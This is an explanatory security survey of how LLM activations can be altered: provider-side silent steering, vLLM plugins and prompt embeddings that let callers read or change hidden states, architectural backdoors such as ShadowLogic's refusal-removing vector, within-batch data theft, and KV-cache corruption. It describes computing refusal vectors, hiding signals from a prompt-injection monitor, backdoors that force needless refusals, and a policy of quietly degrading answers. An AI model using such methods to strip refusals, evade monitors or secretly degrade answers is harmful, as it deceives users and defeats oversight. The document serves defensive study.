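There is no publicly confirmed case of an inference provider tampering with a customer's activations. Most published audits would have missed such tampering, so the lack of cases is weak evidence that it never happens. A better reason to think it is rare is that providers have better ways to get the same results.

The nearest thing to a real case involves a developer serving its own closed model. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a document describing its tests and safeguards. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the next day, quotes the relevant passage in full. For requests about building frontier language models, Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness without telling the user, through "methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning".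 Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of added weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

The passage shows that Anthropic, which had complete control over weights, prompts and answers, considered steering a practical way to make a model's answers worse without telling the customer. It also supports part of the dominance argument, because Anthropic listed two simpler methods alongside steering. It does not show that Anthropic steered any request, since steering was one of three methods the company might use. Anthropic had also published the policy, which a dishonest provider would not do.

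The essay suggests that secrecy makes a safeguard harder to get around. People who try to do so often test many prompts and learn from each refusal, but they learn little from an answer that is only slightly worse. A hidden prompt would serve the same purpose. The secrecy harms honest users, who are unable to report mistakes they don't notice.

The policy lasted about a day. After strong criticism from AI researchers, Anthropic announced late on June 10 that it would openly move such requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the revision in a note dated June 11. Customers had learned of the original plan from Anthropic's document, and had little chance in that time to discover it from the answers.

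## Which serving features let a caller read or change hidden states?

A company that runs a model can steer it at any time, but its customers normally only send and receive text. Whether they can also read or change hidden states depends on the serving engine and on which features the operator has enabled. In vLLM, some features let a caller read hidden states and others let a caller change them.

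Read access makes an attack easier to prepare, though it can't change an answer. Someone who could read the hidden states of a clinic's fine-tuned chatbot could compute a steering vector on that exact model, instead of relying on one from the public parent model that might not work on the fine-tuned version.

### Saving hidden states

vLLM has been able to save hidden states since version 0.18. The main purpose is to train draft models, which are small models that guess a larger model's next tokens to speed it up. Schmitt-Ulms explains that vLLM sets up a dummy draft model, which receives the hidden states and stores them in a KV cache of its own. The code that normally moves cache entries between machines then writes them to disk. The feature has no option for changing the hidden states.

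The operator has to configure hidden-state extraction and choose the layers when starting the server. A caller gets back only the location of a file on the server, because the hidden states are too large to include in a reply. For Qwen3-8B, the hidden states from four layers take up 268 MB for a prompt of about 8,000 tokens. A remote customer can't open the file unless the operator shares the folder.

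vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* describes a setting, off by default, that lets clients choose where the server saves the file of hidden states. It warns that clients could then write to arbitrary locations on the server. This would give them write access to the disk, but not to the model.

### Plugins that accept steering vectors

Changing hidden states in vLLM requires a plugin, such as vllm-lens, which its developers publish from a UK government code repository. According to *vLLM-lens*, the package's PyPI page, a caller can include a steering vector in an ordinary request and specify the layers, strength and token positions for it. The response can also include hidden states, which gives remote callers read access that vLLM's own feature doesn't provide.

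The plugin works on very large models. *vLLM-Lens*, the developers' announcement, reports a test on Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, running across four machines. In a separate test on a 30-billion-parameter model, extracting activations from one layer made vLLM about 20% slower.

IBM's vLLM Hook relies more on the operator. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes passive programming, which reads internal states, from active programming, which changes them. For steering, a configuration file sets the method, strength, layers and vector, and a request can override these settings. The file gives the vector's location on disk, so a caller who overrides that location may only be able to pick another file already on the server, which would give them much less control than sending a vector of their choice.

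A caller who can change only the steering strength could still do harm. EasySteer, a steering framework that Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) built on vLLM, multiplies its steering vector by a strength α before adding it to the hidden states. A positive α strengthens the behaviour the vector represents, and a negative α suppresses it. If an operator has loaded a vector that makes the model refuse more often, a caller who can set α to a negative number may be able to make it refuse less often.

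EasySteer comes with ready-made vectors for eight kinds of use, including control of refusals, so users don't need to know how to compute one. In one demonstration, a vector makes a model answer that the capital of the UK is Paris. Steering also slows the model only a little. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, steering all 28 layers reduced the speed of batch processing by 12.3% for short answers and 6.5% for long ones.

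An operator's own steering vector can also unintentionally change the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering towards some behaviours raised this rate by up to 57%, while steering towards others lowered it by up to 50%.

### One request in a shared batch

A busy server processes many requests together, so a plugin has to steer one of them without changing the others. Suppose Ana has just sent a 500-token prompt, while Ben and Carla are each waiting for the next token of their answers. vLLM runs all 502 tokens through the model in one pass. At each layer, the hidden states form a table with 502 rows, where rows 1 to 500 belong to Ana, row 501 to Ben and row 502 to Carla.

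If Ana's request includes a steering vector, the plugin must add it to her rows only:

h'_i = h_i + α · v for i from 1 to 500, and h'_i = h_i for the other rows

In the next pass, Ana also needs just one new token, so the table has three rows and hers is the first. The plugin must therefore look up the boundaries again on every pass. vllm-lens gets them from two of vLLM's internal records, which hold each request's starting row and ID. It uses the same records to decide whose hidden states to copy when a caller asks to read them.

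If the plugin got a boundary wrong by one row, it would steer Ben's answer as well as Ana's. Ben's prompt would look normal in the logs, and he might not know that the feature exists. The altered keys and values would stay in his part of the KV cache and affect the rest of his answer, even if the plugin made the mistake only once. A similar mistake while reading would send Ana hidden states from Ben's conversation.

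Reusing cached blocks can also carry steering from one request to another. If a plugin steers a request from its first tokens and does not keep the resulting blocks separate, a later customer whose prompt starts with the same text could inherit the change. vLLM can keep requests apart by a salt, an extra value that the caller sends with a request, but it uses none by default. An operator who steers some requests should therefore give them their own salt or turn off cache reuse for them.

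There is no evidence that vllm-lens has either problem. But vLLM's own cache code does similar bookkeeping, and Cheong and colleagues found many bugs in it. A plugin also depends on internal records that may change between versions. Schmitt-Ulms gives the work of keeping up with such changes as one reason for building extraction into vLLM.

### Who can send the arguments

| Feature | What a caller can do | What the operator must do first |
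|---|---|---|
| vLLM's hidden-state extraction | Save hidden states to a file on the server | Configure it when starting the server |
| vllm-lens | Read and change hidden states | Install it |
| vLLM Hook | Read hidden states, or override the settings for changing them | Install it and choose a configuration |
| EasySteer | Change hidden states, if the calling program lets customers fill in the steering request | Run the model through it |

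vllm-lens needs the least setup because of how vLLM treats plugins. vLLM has a cautious rule for endpoint plugins, which add new web addresses to the server, and loads them only if the operator names them. It loads general plugins automatically unless the operator restricts the list, and vllm-lens registers itself as a general plugin on installation.

In June 2025, vLLM's maintainers merged afeldman-nm's *Expose custom args in OpenAI APIs*, which lets callers pass extra named arguments to plugins in ordinary API requests.

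An API key does little to limit callers' ability to read or change hidden states. vLLM checks the key only on certain URL paths, and the unprotected path /invocations leads to the same inference functions. Even where the check applies, it only confirms that the caller is a customer and doesn't limit what they can put in a request.

vLLM recommends placing the server behind a gateway that forwards only approved addresses. This blocks /invocations, but a steering vector can travel inside a normal chat request to an approved address. The gateway also has to inspect the request and remove any fields that customers have no reason to send.

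### The clinic's safety monitor

Suppose the clinic sells access to its chatbot to pharmacies, which build it into their own apps. The clinic wants to catch prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions hidden in text that the model reads. Ko and colleagues describe a monitor that reads the hidden state of the last prompt token and estimates the probability that the model's next action will follow an injected instruction. The clinic installs vllm-lens to supply the hidden states. Its gateway checks each pharmacy's key and forwards the rest of the request unchanged.

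A developer at one pharmacy can now ask for the hidden states of any prompt. By comparing those for harmful and harmless requests, the developer can compute a refusal vector for the clinic's private model and send it back with a request. The attack doesn't require the clinic's private weights, because the server provides the hidden states.

An attacker may gain little, since anyone can download an uncensored chatbot. The clinic's model is a more useful target if it contains information that public models lack, or if it can act for the user, for example by looking up patient records, because its refusals then protect something the attacker can't get elsewhere. The clinic would be safer if the records system checked permissions itself, regardless of the model's request.

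The monitor is also at risk because it reads the same hidden states the developer can change. A vector added at an earlier layer could hide the signal the monitor is meant to detect. The developer would have to know what the monitor reads or find out by trial and error, but the clinic would have installed the means to add such a vector along with the monitor.

A dishonest pharmacy has little reason to steer the answers that its own customers see, because it can simply rewrite them.

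The clinic can fix the problem by having its gateway remove the plugin's arguments from every customer request and letting only its monitoring software add them. It could also limit the tool itself to reading hidden states. For example, vLLM Hook puts capture and steering into separate components, so a clinic that needs only monitoring can leave out the steering component. The number of operators that expose such arguments is unknown, but it is probably small, since the developers of vllm-lens present it as a research tool for studying large models.

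### Vectors in place of text

Prompt embeddings, the vectors a caller sends in place of text, give write access without any plugin. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* says that these vectors don't have to match any token in the vocabulary, and that the caller can place them in any chat message, including the system message. The operator must set a flag to allow this, and the documentation says to do so only for trusted users, but the reason it gives is that a vector of the wrong shape may crash the engine.

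A caller who adds δ to a token's input vector changes the later layers only indirectly. The hidden state after layer 10 becomes

h'_10 = h_10 + δ + Δ

where Δ is the total change that δ causes in the updates from layers 1 to 10. With a hook after layer 10, Δ is zero and the attacker gets exactly the change they chose. With prompt embeddings, the attacker has to find a δ for which δ + Δ has the desired effect. This normally takes gradients from a copy of the model or a close relative, and some changes may be out of reach. A hook can also keep changing the hidden states of tokens that the model generates, while prompt embeddings affect those only through attention.

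Access to the input layer alone can be enough for an attack. Fort's attacks changed hidden states there, and the figures for Pythia-70M imply that controlling one vector is nearly 200 times as powerful as controlling one token of text. The ratio may be very different for a current model.

Prompt embeddings also weaken filters that read incoming prompts. vLLM puts placeholder tokens where the vectors will go, so the filter has no words to check there. A filter on the model's answers would still work.

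An operator can use prompt embeddings without letting customers supply them. NVIDIA documents a design in which a proxy receives customers' text, converts it to embeddings and forwards them to the model server. Customers can send only text, as long as they can't reach the model server directly.

For models that accept images, vLLM's *Multimodal Inputs* describes a separate flag, again for trusted users only, that lets callers skip the image encoder and send vectors in place of its output. This flag makes Fort's argument about images much stronger, because callers are no longer limited to choosing pixels.

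Another documented behaviour could let one customer replace another's image, even if neither flag is set. A caller can attach an ID to an image so that vLLM doesn't have to process it again. If two callers use the same ID for different images, vLLM uses the first caller's image for both. An attacker who guessed a victim's ID and used it first could therefore make the model answer the victim's question about the wrong image. The vLLM project advises clients to use random IDs, but the code examples in *Multimodal Inputs* use the image's web address, which is often easy to guess. Clients that send no ID avoid the problem, because vLLM then identifies each image by its contents.

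### Flaws in loading the vectors

The known security flaws in prompt embeddings are in how vLLM loads the vectors. The main one is CVE-2025-62164 (a CVE number identifies a publicly reported vulnerability). GitHub Advisory Database's *vLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE* (2025) credits Omri Fainaro and Bary Levy of the AXION Security Research Team with discovering it.

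A caller may send the vectors as a sparse tensor, which lists only the non-zero numbers and their positions. vLLM uses PyTorch to expand this into a full table, writing each number at its stated position. PyTorch stopped checking the positions by default in version 2.8.0, so a malicious caller could give a position outside the table and corrupt other parts of the server's memory. This could crash the server and might let the attacker run code on it.

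The flaw affected vLLM from version 0.10.2 until 0.11.1, and anyone with access to the Completions API could exploit it. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* gives it a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. Red Hat calls the API unauthenticated but based the score on an attacker with some privileges. Both can be true because each vLLM operator decides whether to require a key.

*CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists the vLLM flaw as patched in version 0.11.1, but that patch only turned prompt embeddings off by default. In January 2026, the GitHub Advisory Database entry *vLLM introduced enhanced protection for CVE-2025-62164* (2026) warned that callers could still crash any server whose operator had turned the feature back on. Version 0.13.0 added the missing check. The remaining flaw got its own number, CVE-2026-56340, only in June 2026, so an operator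 who followed only CVE numbers could have thought for months that 0.11.1 was safe. NVD rates the main effect of CVE-2026-56340 as loss of service, with some potential for memory corruption.

The check later turned out to have a gap, because PyTorch's setting for checking positions applies to the whole running program. When vLLM loaded several embeddings from chat requests at the same time, one task could switch the check off while another still needed it. NVD's *CVE-2026-73557 Detail* (2026) scores the flaw 6.3 (medium), and the only impact included in that score is a limited effect on availability. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-73557* (2026), listed no known exploitation on the day NVD published the flaw.

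| Flaw | Affected vLLM versions | Prompt embeddings in those versions | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-62164 | 0.10.2 until 0.11.1 | Open to every API user | Crash, possibly the attacker's code running on the server |
| CVE-2026-56340 | 0.10.2 until 0.13.0 | Off by default from 0.11.1 | Crash or exhausted resources, possibly memory corruption |
| CVE-2026-73557 | 0.20.2rc0 until 0.26.0 | Off by default | Limited loss of service |

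Attackers can trigger other bugs without corrupted positions. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026) describes a crash that any authorised user could cause by sending only prompt embeddings to a server running a model with M-RoPE, a way of encoding token positions. *PYSEC-2026-2019*, in the public vulnerability database OSV, covers a crash caused by image embeddings of the wrong shape, which vLLM fixed in version 0.11.1. vLLM now also limits how much memory an embedding can use, because a sparse tensor of a few hundred bytes could expand to hundreds of gigabytes.

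None of these advisories describes an attack that steers a model. An attacker who could run code on the server would have simpler options than steering. The fixes don't restrict the numbers in a well-formed vector, so an operator who runs version 0.26.0 and allows prompt embeddings still lets every caller choose what enters the first layer.

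## Can a downloaded model alter its own activations when it runs?

A downloaded model can change its own hidden states even if the operator has turned off every feature that accepts vectors from callers, because the code that changes them can be part of the download. Many downloads include code as well as weights, and anyone who runs the model runs that code too.

### What comes with the weights

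To use a set of weights, a computer needs the model's architecture, which is the exact series of operations that turns a prompt into a prediction. It also needs a way to read the weights from disk. The model's publisher can supply instructions for both.

Many PyTorch models store their weights with pickle, Python's built-in method for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding an object, and those steps can import other software and call its functions. A malicious file can therefore run code on a user's computer as soon as the user loads it.

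Hugging Face's transformers library includes code for well-known architectures, and publishers of unusual architectures can add their own Python files. The library runs these files only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code option. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) point out that models from Microsoft and Salesforce need this option, so users have little reason to be suspicious when asked to turn it on.

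Publishers also distribute models as computation graphs, which list every operation, such as a multiplication or an addition, and show which results feed into which later steps. ONNX is a widely used format of this kind, designed to let a model built in one framework run in another. The graph defines the whole calculation, so running the model also runs any extra steps that someone has added.

| Part of the package | When it acts | What it could do to activations |
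|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | On loading | Run code that installs a hook |
| Custom model code | On loading and during every request | Change any layer's hidden states |
| Computation graph | During every request | Add steps between layers |
| Weight-only file | Supplies numbers when the model loads | Nothing beyond the effect of the weights themselves |

Safetensors and GGUF are weight-only formats. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes safetensors as preventing code execution by design. This design makes loading the file much safer, but the same repository can still contain custom code, and the file can hold an extra vector for that code to use. The weights can also come from malicious training.

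Attackers can also target the conversion to safetensors. The security company HiddenLayer built a malicious PyTorch model that let its researchers impersonate the bot that converts models on Hugging Face. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an attacker could have impersonated the bot to replace other people's models.

### The parts of an architectural backdoor

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word. An architectural backdoor puts this behaviour in the model's code or graph instead of its weights. It has a trigger detector, an altered computation that runs when the detector finds the trigger, and a normal path for all other inputs. Briglia and colleagues combine them in one line:

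h' = h + T(x) · s

Here T(x) is 1 if the prompt x contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and s is a steering vector. Without the trigger, h' equals h and the model gives its usual answers. Ordinary tests will therefore miss the backdoor unless they happen to include the trigger. The publisher can build the detector from ordinary arithmetic on the token numbers, so that it resembles the code around it.

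Retraining changes only the weights, so it may not remove the backdoor. The detector has no weights, and the publisher can store s as a fixed value that training doesn't change. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, describes a test by Langford and colleagues on image classifiers. After the researchers wiped all the weights and retrained the model on clean data, the architectural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, while a backdoor in the weights worked less than 2% of the time.

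This result may not apply to a steering vector, which works only because a direction in the hidden states has a particular meaning under the current weights. If the model were retrained from scratch, the vector would probably point in a meaningless direction. Most people who download a model only fine-tune it, though, and the vector would be more likely to still work after fine-tuning.

Miah and Bi (2024), in *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor*, avoided the problem by adding random noise instead of a chosen vector. They put their backdoor into BERT and DistilBERT, two older language models, which they used to classify text. On texts labelled by emotion, BERT's accuracy was 92.7% without the backdoor, 92.6% with the backdoor but no trigger, and 23.6% when the trigger was present. In three tests, fine-tuning on a new dataset barely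 weakened the effect.

Miah and Bi call their attack "defence-aware" because they tested it against defences that try to find the trigger in the text. One of these, BDDR, removes words in turn and measures how the model's output probabilities change. It did almost nothing, since the noise made the output random anyway. Another, ONION, looks for words that make a sentence less natural, and it worked much better. It raised accuracy on triggered news articles from 34.1% to 81.8%, and on financial news from 9.3% to 54.8%. Miah and Bi describe the increase on financial news as slight, which understates a gain of 45.5 percentage points. Their backdoor also could only make the model guess, not give a particular answer.

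### A graph that removes refusals

In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) gave the attacker more control with a vector that stops refusals. This "uncensoring vector" is the average difference in hidden states between 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, taken at the layer where the difference was largest. They put the vector into the model's ONNX graph, along with a detector for a secret phrase at the start of the prompt.

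The model receives the phrase only in the prompt phase, so the graph leaves a marker in the KV cache to keep the backdoor active for the rest of the answer. The graph removes the phrase before the model's layers process the prompt. An operator who logs prompts as they arrive would still have a record of the phrase.

On AdvBench, the attack raised the success rate from 0% to 62% for Phi-3 mini and from 0% to 70% for Llama 3.2 3B. Answers took about 1.2% longer, or 5 milliseconds on top of 400. The researchers don't explain in the results section how they judged success, so the figures may include vague answers. They also report that ordinary answers looked the same as before, but give no benchmark scores.

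It is unclear how well ShadowLogic hides its trigger check. The paper's introduction describes disguising the check as a matrix multiplication, but the method section puts it in an ONNX "If" node, which an inspector could find by searching for conditional steps. Schulz and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning.

Suppose the clinic had built its chatbot from an ONNX file that a stranger uploaded. The stranger could pose as a patient, type the phrase and get an answer that the chatbot should have refused to give. As with a steering plugin, this would matter most if the chatbot could look up patient records.

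Other backdoors harm people who use the model in good faith. Briglia and colleagues tested such backdoors in models that answer questions about images. The triggers in these tests were common words, which a user could type without knowing about the backdoor. One steering vector made the models refuse harmless questions. It worked every time on Qwen3-VL-8B, and 98.7% and 99.8% of the time on two test sets for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Another made the models call other makes of car BMWs, with near-perfect success on 7,517 photos. Accuracy without the trigger was unchanged.

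A publisher could try to make a medical chatbot favour one brand of painkiller in the same way. However, naming a car's make takes only a word or two, so the result doesn't show that the method would work as reliably in a long answer about drug interactions.

### One user's request changing another's

An altered graph can also mix data between users whose requests the server processes together. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who gets such a graph into a service and then sends requests to the service as an ordinary user.

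Suppose Ana is the attacker and Ben's request is in the same batch. When the graph detects the trigger in Ana's prompt, it can carry out one of three attacks:

- "Get" sends Ana a copy of Ben's answer.
- "Set" replaces Ben's answer with Ana's.
- "Steer" changes the computation for Ben's request, so that the model answers him in a way Ana has chosen.

Get and Set copy data directly from one user's place in the batch to another's, so they work whenever the trigger activates them. Küchler and colleagues therefore didn't run experiments on them. Together, Get and Set added 19 operations to Gemma-2B's graph, which has more than 4,000, and 8 KB to a 5.7 GB file.

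Steering is less certain, so it was tested on three models with 100 text samples. Each test changed one or two layers, using weight changes learned through fine-tuning and applied only when the trigger was present. The table gives the success rate for the best choice of layers, with the unmodified model's rate in brackets.

| Goal | Gemma-2B | Qwen2-VL-2B | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the user's question | 88% (8%) | 100% (6%) | 99% (5%) |
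| Refuse to help | 100% (0%) | 100% (29%) | 100% (11%) |
| Threaten to report the user | 99% (2%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

The choice of layers mattered a great deal. Changing layers 6 and 7 in Gemma produced the threat only 3% of the time. This is a small obstacle for an attacker, who can try every layer before uploading the model. Making the model repeat Ben's question in its answer also helps an attacker steal the question, if the attacker can read the answer.

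The attacker can't choose who shares a batch, so targeting one person would be difficult. The attack also requires the service to run a graph from an untrusted source for several customers at once. Küchler and colleagues consider this most likely when third parties convert models to other formats or upload fine-tuned versions to public sites.

They also built a tool that checks a graph before anyone uses it. It labels each number with the user it came from, follows the labels through every operation, and reports any output that depends on more than one user. They ran it on 1,680 ONNX files from Hugging Face and proved that 361 kept users separate. Another 269 leaked information between users, apparently by accident, because a quantisation step used the smallest and largest values in the whole batch. For the remaining 1,050, the tool neither proved that users were kept separate nor found a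 leak.

Each proof covers only the input sizes that the researchers tested, so it could miss a backdoor that activates at another size. The tool also wouldn't detect ShadowLogic, which changes only the request that contains the secret phrase.

### What scans of public models have found

*4M Models Scanned* (2025), from the security company Protect AI, reports that its scanner, Guardian, had checked 4.47 million model versions by April 1, 2025, and flagged 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues across 51,700 models. Childress and colleagues claim that all of these issues were structures resembling architectural backdoors, but the figure covers issues of every kind. Guardian looks for architectural backdoors among other things, and Protect AI gives no separate count of them. It also flags any file that can run arbitrary code, whatever the code is for.

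Later in the survey, Childress and colleagues more cautiously call the flagged files suspicious rather than confirmed attacks, because no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger the hidden branches. Similarly, an earlier scan by Protect AI found that 3,354 of more than 400,000 models used functions that could run arbitrary code, but this doesn't show that anyone had used them maliciously.

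Ali and Case provide better evidence of actual attacks because they loaded and ran the models. Their tool records what each model asks the operating system to do, such as opening a network connection. They scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three public sites between March 25 and May 5, 2026, and found 41 malicious ones, or about one in 3,500. All were on Hugging Face. They describe only two as real-world malware. One let an outsider control the user's computer and had been downloaded 108 times when they detected it, three days after its upload. The other collected information about the computer and sent it out.

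Both pieces of malware attacked the user's computer rather than changing the model's answers. This is to be expected from an attacker who can run code, since stolen passwords are worth more to most criminals than a biased chatbot. But the scan could not have found a typical architectural backdoor, because adding a vector to a hidden state involves no unusual request to the operating system. The scan is good evidence that people upload malicious models, but almost no evidence of how many contain architectural backdoors.

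### Publishing a malicious fine-tuned model instead

A publisher can also train a backdoor into the weights. This is often the better option for an attacker, because the model can be distributed as a safetensors file with no custom code and should work in any serving engine that supports its architecture. An architectural backdoor fails if the victim loads the weights into the architecture's standard code. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) cites research in which trained backdoors had high success rates, and findings suggesting that they can survive safety training.

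Trained backdoors may leave evidence in the weights. Khilar (2026) tested this on two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, a calculation using only the weights ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the whole vocabulary. Training the model to avoid the test could push the trigger out of first place overall, but it still ranked first in at least one part of each model. A test like this would miss an architectural backdoor that left the weights unchanged.

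An architectural backdoor is most useful to someone who repackages a trusted model, because the original weights still match the developer's copy and the attacker doesn't need to do any training. Briglia and colleagues computed their refusal vector from only 32 pairs of prompts and stored it alongside the weights, so a weight comparison that also checked for added entries would find it. ShadowLogic stores its vector in the computational graph instead.

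### What checks can miss

The simplest protection is to refuse remote code and require weight-only files, though this doesn't stop backdoors in the weights themselves. Some legitimate models won't run without their own code, so an operator may have to give them up or have someone review the code. Turning off trust_remote_code also doesn't restrict ONNX graphs or packages that a developer installs separately, including the serving plugins described earlier. Briglia and colleagues give the example of a GitHub package that claims to make a model faster but installs a backdoored version of its architecture.

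Scanning is a weak substitute for refusing pickle files. Four existing scanners caught between 29% and 93% of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) showed that a malicious file can evade both the scanners on public sites and the restricted loader that PyTorch uses by default. Hugging Face usually flags a suspicious model but leaves it available, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*.

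**Can a person find the backdoor by reading the code?** Briglia and colleagues gave 14 machine learning practitioners a clean and a backdoored file for each of two models, and asked which version they preferred. Eight chose the backdoored file for one model and ten for the other, and nobody raised a security concern. The researchers then warned them about a possible backdoor and gave them five more minutes. One person found one of the two backdoors. The group was small and had little time, but the participants already had the right files, which made their task easier than a real review.

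Comparing a graph with a trusted original is more reliable because software can list every added operation. Schulz and colleagues recommend signing the complete graph, keeping a public registry of hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file) for trusted models, and checking the graph again at each deployment. They note that ONNX has no built-in check of this kind.

A valid signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but a malicious publisher can sign a backdoored model. Proof of which software a server is running doesn't help either if the approved graph is already malicious. Hashes also change when somebody legitimately converts or optimises a model, so a registry would need an entry for each version.

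An operator can avoid other people's graphs by exporting one from trusted code and weights, but the software that exports or compiles it must also be trustworthy. In the ImpNet attack, a malicious compiler adds the backdoor while translating the model for the hardware, so a review of the original code would not reveal it.

An operator can also look for signs of a backdoor while the model runs. Briglia and colleagues measured how much the hidden states change direction from one layer to the next, and trained a detector on normal requests. On Qwen3-VL, the detector flagged all 500 requests with the trigger and 2.6% of normal ones. On BLIP, which they used for image search, it flagged 92.4% of requests with the trigger and 9.9% of normal ones. Even at 2.6%, a service with 10,000 normal requests a day would get about 260 false alarms daily.

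The detector can raise an alarm only after someone has used the trigger, but the alarm can help identify the trigger. In 499 of the 500 Qwen3-VL cases, the researchers traced the alarm to the trigger word. An operator could then search for that word in the logs of past requests.

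## Can a shared or networked key-value cache be corrupted?

An operator who runs trusted code and unaltered weights still has to protect the KV cache, which holds keys and values that the server computed for earlier text, often from someone else. An attacker who changes them, or gets the server to store misleading ones, can affect later answers to other people.

### How a server finds text it has already processed

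vLLM splits each prompt into blocks of 16 tokens and gives every block a cache key. This is a short code that the engine uses as a label, and it has nothing to do with the keys in the attention formula. The engine computes it as

cache key of block n = hash(cache key of block n − 1, tokens of block n)

where the hash function turns any input into a number of fixed length. Each cache key therefore depends on all the text up to the end of its block. When a new prompt arrives, the engine computes the cache keys from the beginning and reuses stored blocks until it reaches a cache key it doesn't have. From there it runs the model as usual. This is called prefix reuse.

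Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Cache Me, Catch You* that vLLM, SGLang, and the commercial services of OpenAI and Google turn on prefix reuse by default. vLLM also shares stored blocks between users by default, according to *HijackKV*.

Prefix reuse doesn't help when prompts share text after different openings. For example, two patients might paste in different notes and then ask about the same leaflet. Position-independent reuse looks up a chunk of text by its own tokens, wherever it appears. The reused keys and values are somewhat wrong because the server computed them after different text. These systems recompute 10–20% of the reused entries to limit the loss of accuracy.

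Operators who run the prompt and generation phases on different machines also send the cache over a network, and some keep it on a standalone server that several copies of the engine read from.

### Overwriting the cache

An attack called History Swapping replaces part of the cache while the model is still writing its answer. Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025) tested it on Qwen 3 models in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*. They first ran a model on a question about the life cycle of stars and saved its cache. They then asked the same model for a technical explanation of espresso extraction and, at a chosen point in the answer, overwrote the most recent part of the cache with an equally long piece of the saved one.

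The experiment covered 324 combinations of model, answer length, timing, amount replaced and layers. The swap changed the answer's topic to stars in 64 of them, all of which involved every layer. Swapping only the first or last quarter of the layers never changed the topic. Judging by the settings, 108 runs involved every layer, so swapping across all layers worked about 59% of the time.

Replacing more of the cache wasn't always more effective. In one set of runs, Qwen3-8B could write up to 2,048 tokens, and the swap came at about token 819. When 25% of the cache was replaced, the model kept writing about coffee for a long stretch before it changed topic. At 50%, the answer degenerated into repeating "1000". At 75%, the model started writing about stars immediately.

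Late swaps disturbed the structure of the answer more than early ones. When Ganesh and colleagues overwrote the last quarter of the layers in Qwen3-14B at about token 819 or 1,228, a numbered list repeated some of its numbers. The same swap at about token 409 didn't have this effect, and neither did swaps in the first quarter of the layers. Even after long passages about stars, the models usually finished with a table of espresso variables, which suggests that this plan was set early.

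The count of 64 may understate how effective the attack is. When the limit was 4,096 tokens, half of the answers ended by token 2,034, so a swap scheduled for 60% of the limit would often have come after the answer was finished. But the study used only one pair of topics, and a user who asked about coffee would notice an explanation of supernovae. A subtler attacker could swap in the cache from a similar question that included a hidden instruction, such as to favour a brand of painkiller. Ganesh and colleagues didn't test this.

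Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?*, damaged the cache without putting another text in its place. They call their method malicious token injection, although it adds no tokens. It changes the stored attention key of token j:

k'_j = k_j + δ_j

The change δ_j can add random noise to the key, rotate it without altering its length, or set it to zero. When a later token compares its query q with this key, the result shifts by q · δ_j, which is at most the length of q times the length of δ_j. A small change to one key therefore has a limited effect on any single comparison.

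Strong changes reduced the F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answers) from 77.4 to 7.2 on SQuAD, a test in which the model finds answers in a passage. They also reduced accuracy at telling positive from negative sentences by over 23%. But the effect varied by model and type of change. Rotation reduced GPT-2 Medium's accuracy at predicting the next token by 16.7%, while zeroing keys did not reduce LLaMA-2 7B's accuracy.

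Hossain and colleagues also tested three quick defences, including one that clears parts of the cache at intervals, but the results can't show whether they work. GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 scored 60% with or without the defences, because the attack in this test was too mild to lower the score. Gemma-7B scored 0% even without an attack because of a fault in the test setup.

Both methods need write access to the server's memory, its stored cache or the traffic between its parts. Someone who has taken over the whole server has simpler options, so the methods suit an attacker who controls only a cache store or a network link, or who can induce hardware faults. *CacheTrap* (2025) uses such faults to alter cached values, and *BlockJack* (2026) uses them to alter the mapping that links each request to its blocks.

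### Getting the server to store a misleading entry

An attacker who can't access the server's memory can still influence the cache by sending an ordinary request. Suppose the clinic's chatbot runs on a service that uses position-independent reuse and shares one cache among all users.

1. Ana sends A, a short string of tokens that she has prepared, followed by C, the clinic's public leaflet on painkillers.
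2. The server processes both and stores the result. From the second layer onwards, the leaflet's keys and values depend on A, because attention has passed information from A to the tokens of C.
3. Ben sends B, a list of his own medicines, followed by C, and asks whether he can take ibuprofen with aspirin.
4. The server recognises the leaflet and reuses the keys and values from Ana's request.

Ben's prompt contains no part of A, but the model processes the leaflet as though it came after A and may give the answer Ana chose.

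Exact-prefix matching blocks the attack at step 4. Ben's prompt begins with B, so the cache keys of his first block and all later blocks differ from Ana's, and the server has to process the leaflet again. Ben could reuse Ana's entries only if his prompt began with A, and then the model would have computed the same numbers anyway. K(C | A) denotes the leaflet's attention keys when it follows A. Ben needs K(C | B), and position-independent reuse gives him K(C | A) instead, which prefix reuse never does.

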